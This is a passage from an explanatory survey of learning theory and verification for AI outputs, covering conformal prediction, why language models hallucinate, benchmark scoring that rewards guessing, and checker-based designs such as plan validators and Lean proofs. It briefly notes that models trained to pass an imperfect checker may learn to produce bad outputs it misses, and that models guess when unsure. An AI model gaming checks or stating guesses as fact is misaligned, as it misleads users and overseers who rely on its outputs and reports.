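- Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, let the learner ask which of two cases is closer to a "yes", for example which of two patients looks healthier. Under certain assumptions about the inputs and the noise, a learner of straight-line rules then makes no errors with high probability, where an error means disagreeing with the best possible rule.
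- Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extended the setting with planted inputs to cutoffs with randomly wrong labels.
- Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, accepted that some inputs will always need a second opinion.

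Gangrade and colleagues had in mind a small device, such as a smart speaker, that answers easy requests itself and abstains on hard ones, sending them to a larger model in the cloud. The device learns the right answer only when it sends a request on. Their method sends a random share of disputed requests, so that it eventually catches any rule that makes mistakes. Over T requests, it can keep mistakes to about T^μ and abstentions to about T^(1−μ) more than those of the best mistake-free rule in the class, where the designer chooses μ. Ignoring constants, a million requests would lead to about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions with μ = 1/2, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra abstentions with μ = 1/4. They proved that no method can improve on this trade-off.

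### Choosing an error rate

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow weighed the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining to answer. If a mistake costs $10 and passing a case to a person costs $1, a system with accurate probabilities should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

Banks bought software on terms like these in the 1990s. In a 1998 paper, Yann LeCun and colleagues described a neural network system that read the amounts on cheques. When they designed it, a bank considered such a system economically viable if it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1% and pass the rest to human operators. Both figures could be measured, and neither required a proof. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. It went into use in 1996 and was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

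### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any trained model and doesn't require the true rule to belong to any particular class.

Suppose a model sorts customers' emails into billing, returns, delivery and other, and gives each category a probability. The most common version of the method has four steps:

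1. Set aside 99 labelled emails that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct category. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new email, return every category whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.15.

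If the model assigns a new email a probability of 0.60 for billing, 0.25 for returns, 0.10 for delivery and 0.05 for other, the set contains billing and returns. If it assigns 0.97 to billing, the set contains only billing.

The proof relies on symmetry between the score of the new email's correct category and the 99 other scores. If all 100 emails come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. The set contains the correct category exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. The argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model's sets will be large and so less useful.

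The 90% is an average over emails. If 80% of emails are in English and their sets contain the right category 95% of the time, the sets for other languages could contain it only 70% of the time and the average would still be 90% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). A company can calibrate each language separately if it has enough labelled emails in each. But Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual input under every distribution and still give informative sets. The calibration data will almost never include that exact input, so the company can't use them to learn anything certain about it.

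The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration examples, the long-run rate falls between about 85% and 94% for nine in ten samples. More examples narrow that range.

A system could answer when the set contains one category and otherwise pass the email to a person, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those single answers. Suppose half the emails get a set of one, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get a set of two, which always contains the right category. The sets are right 90% of the time overall, yet one in five of the automatic answers is wrong. To control the error rate of its automatic answers, a company has to calibrate that rate directly.

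### Language models and other uses

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so researchers have had to adapt the method for language models. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split a model's answer into separate claims, scored the confidence in each, and deleted those below a cutoff. They set the cutoff using questions for which people had checked every claim. They could then guarantee that everything left in an answer was correct with a probability of 80–90%, while keeping most of the original text. They tested this on short biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems. If the method deletes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct, so deletion is a form of abstention.

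John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès pointed out two weaknesses in 2024. The filter may be less reliable on some topics than on others, since its guarantee is an average, and a crude confidence score leads it to delete many true claims. They proposed adjusting the cutoff to the topic and offering a lower probability of correctness on hard questions, so that more of the answer survives. The guarantee also requires users' questions to resemble the calibration questions, which a company offering a general chatbot can't ensure. (Developers have another reason to avoid abstention, since many benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.)

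Conformal prediction suits narrower tasks better. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind used it for robots that take instructions through a language model. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The robot gets a set of possible actions from the model, and if the set contains more than one, it asks a person which is meant.

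The *Washington Post* used conformal prediction on election night in 2020 to put ranges around its estimates of the votes still to be counted. The places that report first are not a random sample of all places, so the assumption behind the method's guarantee may not hold. But the ranges can be checked within days, when the full count comes in.

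## Can a language model be guaranteed not to state falsehoods?

Rivest and Sloan's learner abstains whenever its examples don't determine the answer, but language models often answer anyway. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

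Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. They argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

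### From generating statements to classifying them

The proof compares generating statements with a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier must decide whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task come from the training distribution, which is assumed to be free of errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

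generative error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of all possible errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least f. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share r of the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model gives all rejected statements, valid or not, a total probability of r. The valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to rejected errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least f + r − |V|/|E|, and f + r is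 twice the classifier's error rate because valid statements and errors are equally common in the classification task.

For example, suppose every statement gives the birthday of one of 1,000 people, who come up equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200, so it spreads its probability for those people evenly over 365 dates. Each of these statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cutoff of 1/364,000. The classifier accepts the 800 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. The classifier's error rate is 10%, so the bound on the model's error rate is 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about the 200 people and 364 in 365 of those are false.

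Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions, counting "I don't know" as a valid response. They assume that the training text contains questions from the same distribution as users' questions. They call this assumption unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails, and still more where the training text is wrong.

The bound gives no information about true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer each, so the paper proves a separate result for multiple choice. One example is a trigram model, an older design that chooses each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Since both prompts end in "out of", the model can't tell them apart and is wrong at least half the time on average. The cause here is a weak model rather than a missing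 fact. The paper gives the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one.

### Why calibration matters

The model in the birthday example could avoid every error by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then assign all its probability to the 800 birthdays it has learned, which make up 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 20% and the bound would fall below zero. Under the theorem, a model can therefore avoid all errors, but if its classifier makes many mistakes, it must be badly calibrated in this sense.

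Pretraining works against such a model. It usually minimises the average of −log(probability) over the training text, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text that occurs there. Kalai and colleagues also show that δ is the size of the slope of this objective when one scales the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the objective, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ.

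Post-training optimizes for other objectives, so the floor need not apply to a finished assistant. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that its training text omits. To estimate how often such gaps come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one removes a mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. The next mention from the same source therefore has about the same chance of concerning someone new.

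That share of facts seen only once, the singleton rate, is roughly a floor on a calibrated base model's error rate. The errors in this argument concern people whose birthdays never appear in the text, and the single mentions only indicate how common such people are. With N training examples and |E| wrong answers to each question, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the error rate is at least

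singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the floor on the error rate is 18.0%. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, because the estimate is less certain. The floor is nearly the best possible when there are many examples, since another part of the theorem describes a calibrated learner that errs at most about 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples. Large models seldom err on the birthday of a famous person such as Einstein, which appears many times in the training data.

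### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the missing birthdays, but most tests would then give it a lower score. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing still has the higher expected score when a model can search the web but the search fails.

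OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone. If each wrong answer lost a point, the newer model would score −4 and the older −51, while a program that always abstained would score zero.

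Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. This shows what the tests reward, but it is weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations, because it doesn't show how models would behave if developers had trained them for different tests. The newer OpenAI model also shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower accuracy score in return for far fewer errors.

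### Open-rubric tests

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the instructions. A question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule for weighing mistakes against abstentions in the form of a test. The table gives the expected score of answering.

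| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 (t = 50%) | Lose 3 (t = 75%) | Lose 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some examinations for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, work in a similar way. Earlier tests of hallucination also penalised wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model that answers readily scores better than one that often abstains. A single model can score best under every penalty if it is told the penalty and adjusts how readily it answers.

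Tests that state their scoring in this way are called "open-rubric". Kalai and colleagues want developers of established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because one more specialised test would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing. Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announced a version of the work, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

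A model could respond perfectly to such a test and still be unsound. If it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, it may be wrong in almost one answer in ten. It must also estimate its chance of being right, and a penalty does not provide that estimate.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried the approach on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They tested several ways of training it by reinforcement learning with a stated threshold, but none gave consistent gains. A separate component that learned to judge the model's answers and withhold doubtful ones worked better. On a set of trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, replacing a filter based on the model's own confidence with this component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers among those given from 23.0% to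 14.5%.

On a second set of questions, the same component scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The experiments used one computer and only 2,000 training questions, so a large laboratory might do better. But they show that skill at abstaining learned on one distribution may not carry over to another.

Some models contain useful information about when to abstain but don't always use it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each response, they compared the model's strongest tendency to start answering and its strongest tendency to start abstaining. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this comparison ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

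Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of the network in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later parts often counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier using the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default.

### Generating from a language that nobody can identify

Another line of theory concerns what a generator can learn from valid examples alone, with no probabilities and no limit on computing power. Here a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as the set of all true statements of some kind. An opponent picks a target language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears.

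E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner often can't identify the target under these rules. Suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others contains every number from some starting point (0, −1, −2 and so on) upwards. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must guess this eventually, because it could be the target. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2. If this continues forever, the opponent lists every whole number, but the learner never settles on the language that contains them all.

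In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered an easier task. From some point on, every string the generator produces must be valid and must not have appeared among the examples, but the generator doesn't have to name the target. With the whole numbers this is simple, because the generator can always name one larger than any it has seen. They proved that the task is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

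The theorem guarantees that the errors stop after finitely many steps, but it gives no upper limit in advance, and the number of steps may depend on the order of the examples. It therefore gives a user no assurance about any particular output.

### The price in breadth

The generator in the example never produces a negative number, even if the target contains all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has a similar weakness. It keeps moving to narrower candidate languages, and its outputs may end up as a vanishing share of the target.

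*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes how much of a target language a generator can produce while avoiding errors. Kleinberg and Wei had earlier proved that, for any countable collection of languages, one generator can eventually stop making errors and still produce at least half of the target language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. A generator that produces one string for each example it sees cannot guarantee more, because an opponent can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them. A generator that produced nine strings per example could aim for 90%.

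A generator that covers half of the target overall could still leave large gaps, such as a topic it never touches. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also require coverage within every sufficiently large region of related strings. For some collections, the most coverage that can be guaranteed in every such region is zero. If the strings are arranged along two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, the generator that does best on one possible target may do worse than others on a different target, so its designer has to decide which targets matter most.

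Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a generator make errors forever and limit only how often it does so. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 errors in its first million steps. Its error rate approaches zero, although the errors never stop. They proved the following:

- Some collections allow an error rate of zero in this sense, but no generator for them can be sure of ever making its last error.
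- For any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection for which a generator can keep its errors to that rate but no lower.
- For one collection, an opponent can prevent any generator from ever producing a valid string.

Making more errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of the target, and covering less doesn't always lower its error rate. For any error rate above zero and any density up to one half, a collection can be constructed in which no generator can improve on either figure, even by doing worse on the other.

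These forced errors occur only for uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because the programs can be numbered. The hierarchy of error rates is therefore no evidence that a language model must hallucinate at some fixed rate about subjects that follow definable rules.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

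Several researchers and journalists have said that language models will inevitably hallucinate. OpenAI disagrees, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood.

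The example program refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but few people would want it as an assistant. The reduction to classification supports a narrower claim, that a calibrated base model will state falsehoods if its training text leaves out many arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues accept this narrower claim and say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their scoring result shows that guessing is the best strategy on accuracy-only tests, which is a reason to expect hallucinations but not a proof that developers can't remove them.

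Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is more encouraging than the database example because their generator produces endless new valid strings instead of repeating stored ones. However, the generator can output any valid string, while an assistant has to respond to whatever its user asks. The theorem also assumes that every valid string eventually appears among the examples, but many facts never appear in any text.

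To guarantee that it states no falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a model must abstain on any it has not seen. If the training text is correct, Rivest and Sloan's method would answer questions about every birthday in the text and abstain on all others, since any date remains possible for those. A language model could do the same. To extend the guarantee to open-ended questions, its developers would have to ensure that its sources were correct and that it could always determine what they established, and none of these theorems shows how to do that.

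### Measured rates in late 2026

Models have become much better at tests that penalise wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By about the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1 is also harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

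Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini therefore scores higher than Claude if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, which means that it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 96% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Argon was outside the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of all the questions correctly.

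A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the board. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

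OpenAI measures its models' hallucination rates with an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model's rate as 4.2%, changed the figure to 2% within hours, and then changed it back. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made corrections to give its best estimates and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on the model does not give the number of questions in the test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out the margin of error.

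## What can be guaranteed by checking a learned system's outputs?

A system can be sound even if it uses a language model that sometimes states falsehoods. The model proposes outputs, a checker compares each one with a specification, and the system returns only those that pass. The system is then as sound as its checker, however poor the model. Its completeness still depends on the model, because the checker can't accept a correct answer that the model never proposes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this design for planning, and AI systems also use it to produce machine-checked mathematics.

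The checker has to examine the exact output that the system goes on to use. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an AI agent helping someone renew a passport. The agent checks a draft application and records that it is ready. The user then edits a required field, but the successful check stays in the agent's context. That check was correct for the earlier draft, but the agent is about to submit the edited one, which has not been checked. Alglave and Cousot therefore require current evidence at the moment of each action.

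### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose 1% of a model's proposals are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 0.1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts all 1,000 right ones and 99 of the 99,000 wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted proposals are then right, compared with 100% for a perfect checker.

In general, if a share p of the proposals is right and the checker passes a share f of the bad ones, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

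p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Proposals that are right | Accepted outputs that are right, if f = 1% | If f = 0.1% | If f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 100% |

An imperfect checker gives the least protection on hard problems, where the model is rarely right. In the extreme case, the problem has no solution, so every answer is wrong. If a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at such a problem, a checker that accepts 0.1% of wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. A sound checker accepts none, however many attempts the model makes.

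With a sound checker, developers can use more computing power to make up for a weak model. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one right answer in 300 independent attempts. In practice it may need more attempts, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Training can make an imperfect checker less reliable. If developers reward a model for passing the check, the model may learn to produce the kinds of bad proposals the checker misses, which raises f.

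A model may also be poor at checking its own outputs. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment on graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when the experimenters took its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but even then a short program could easily and reliably check a colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of every connection.

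### Constrained decoding

The weakest checks cover only the form of an output. In constrained decoding, a program tracks the text as the model writes it and blocks any token that would break a given grammar. For example, if a price must be a number, the program blocks the quotation mark that would turn it into text. Checking during generation means the system does not write a whole output and then throw it away.

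*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks that required output in JSON, a standard data format, with prescribed fields and types. The models produced the required form on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constrained decoding, and on all 14 with it. The faster of two constraint programs slowed generation by only a few per cent.

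The content often improved as well. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text or with a dollar sign, and the values were correct once the program forced them to write numbers. Constraining a one-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average content score from 0.77 to 0.99, compared with 0.78 for an unconstrained model three times its size.

Another task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search. The grammar allowed a single request, so the output passed. The model scored 0.2 with or without constraints. The Llama model requested both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

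Other methods enforce more than grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) also rules out type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. This more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the share of programs that worked. *AGDecode* (2026) adds rules that depend on context or meaning. Each of these constraints excludes some wrong programs, but a program can satisfy all of them and still compute the wrong result. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) states that constrained decoding "does not ensure the soundness of the output".

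Even the guarantee of form holds only if the model finishes before reaching its length limit. Otherwise, the output breaks off in the middle. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) applies constrained decoding to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. It shows one model repeating the same "if" statement until it reached the limit. The paper's method brought the share of outputs with valid syntax close to 100% in most settings, but not all.

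### Plan validators

A plan validator checks what a plan would do in a formal model of the world. The most widely used one, VAL, simulates the plan from the starting state. At each step it checks the action's preconditions, and at the end it checks whether the goal has been met, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes.

Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to reach London. The truck can be loaded only when it is in the same city as the package. VAL accepts the plan "load, drive to London, unload" but rejects "drive to London, load, unload" at the second step, because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. VAL checks a plan in one pass, whereas finding a plan may require searching an enormous number of sequences.

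Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan by themselves but were good at suggesting plans. In their LLM-Modulo proposal, several critics examine each suggested plan. Critics such as VAL check whether the plan is correct, while critics of style may be language models. If a plan fails, the system returns the critics' objections to the language model, which tries again. An expert helps to write the formal model of the domain once, but nobody guides the language model through individual problems, because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer.

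GPT-4 alone produced valid plans only about 12% of the time on average. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld, a standard set of block-restacking problems, and to 70% on delivery problems. On a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, success was only about 10%. The system was equally sound in all three cases because VAL had approved every plan it returned. It was far less complete on the disguised problems because the model seldom suggested a plan that worked.

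Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues then tried the method on four scheduling tasks written in ordinary English, allowing ten rounds of criticism (*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, 2024). The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
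| Trip Planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Critics helped much less when good suggestions were rare. On the 200 hardest trips, each covering ten cities, GPT-4o solved none on its own and six with critics.

Gundawar and colleagues describe every output of the system as "guaranteed correct", but the guarantee covers only what the critics check. In Meeting Planning, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. The critic checks only that each planned meeting is feasible, so it would pass a plan to meet one friend even if there was time for five.

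Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best conventional planner in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues described earlier, so the claim that language models cannot plan is now out of date. The researchers used VAL only to discard bad plans and gave the models no feedback. On their 360 tasks, a system that filtered Gemini's plans in this way would return its 245 valid plans and no invalid ones.

A validator also makes it safe to combine planners. Gemini did better than the conventional planner on four of the eight kinds of task, including one about making sandwiches, where it solved 44 of 45 tasks and the conventional planner solved 23. It did worse on problems about planetary rovers, solving 16 while the conventional planner solved 31. Running both programs on every task and keeping any plan that VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 tasks.

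Other recent results are weaker. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a language model on Blocksworld problems that take at most 12 steps. It produced valid plans for 67.5% of them, but for only 40% after the researchers renamed all the predicates (the terms that describe the blocks' positions), a change that leaves the correct plans the same. The model always gave an answer, so without a validator its user would have received an invalid plan for 60% of the renamed problems.

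Conventional planners need much less computation for the problems they can solve, so Kambhampati and colleagues recommend their method for problems that are hard to state in a planner's language but easy to check one constraint at a time, such as planning a holiday with a budget and a list of preferences.

### Learning that only orders a search

A model can also help without writing any part of the answer. Suppose a program must find a divisor of 8,051. It only needs to try the 24 primes up to 89, and a learned model suggests which to try first. If the model suggests 83, the program succeeds at once (8,051 = 83 × 97). After a bad suggestion, the program may need 24 divisions, but it still gives the right answer. The search is also complete because the model only orders the candidates. If the model could discard candidates, it might discard 83, and the program would miss the divisor.

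*Ultraconstructive Model Theory via Bounded Adversarial Finite Structures* (Mannucci, 2026) proves a general version of this for a game in which one player builds a mathematical structure and another looks for flaws in it. Neural networks may choose the moves, but only from a list of legal ones, and a symbolic judge decides the result. The networks can therefore change which result the game reaches, but they cannot make the judge certify a false one. The experiments are tiny, and the largest reported check covered 128 cases.

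AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 for olympiad geometry problems, divides the work in a similar way. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts. If the engine does not reach the goal, a language model suggests an extra point, line or circle, and the engine tries again.

For example, suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine may not find a proof until the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. A random point on AB would only add facts that do not help.

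AlphaGeometry's proofs are only as reliable as its engine. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (Bordg, 2026), the engine contains 75 rules that people coded as known theorems. It does not verify these rules and has no formal proof of soundness, so experts often have to review its output. It also works only on problems that its specialized language can express, which include about 88% of the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

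### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a complete proof in any area of mathematics that someone has formalised. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry's successor, learned by writing Lean proofs and finding out which ones passed. It needed far more problems than people had formalised. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise problem whose proof Lean can check. To solve a hard Olympiad problem, AlphaProof generated variants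 and trained on those before trying again.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* concludes that kernel checking completely eliminates hallucinations. This is true of the steps of a proof, provided the kernel is correct, but the check does not ensure that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Other systems soon went further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that write Lean proofs:

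- Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems.
- AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult contest for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.
- Aristotle and AxiomProver each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

People worked closely with AI on some of the longer proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent and two human experts formalised the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a general inequality about integrals. Over ten days, one mathematician guided the formalisation of a result in mathematical physics. By November 2026, AI systems had also written machine-checked proofs that settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

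Researchers can let models make a very large number of attempts at a proof, most of them wrong, because Lean is a sound checker and rejects the failures automatically. Without a proof assistant, somebody has to read the argument, as the graders did for Gemini's Olympiad solutions in 2025.

### Translating everyday text into logic

Mathematicians can state a theorem in Lean, but most questions about contracts, medical notes or news reports are written in ordinary language. A learned translator has to turn them into logic for a solver, and if it mistranslates a question, the solver may correctly solve the wrong problem.

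Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the "autoformalization gap" in *Sequent-Prover*. Their models write problems for Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of statements can all be true together. To show that a claim follows from some premises, a model adds the claim's negation to the premises and checks for a contradiction, as in the method described earlier for verifying logic programs.

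This test can go badly wrong when the premises contradict each other. Suppose a lease imposes a fee for late payment and a letter shows that Ann paid late. If the translator mistakenly adds that Ann paid on time, the premises can't all be true, whatever else is added, so Z3 will appear to prove any claim, including that Ann owes nothing. A careful system therefore first checks whether the premises are consistent. This check catches contradictions, but not a plausible misreading, such as a wrong date.

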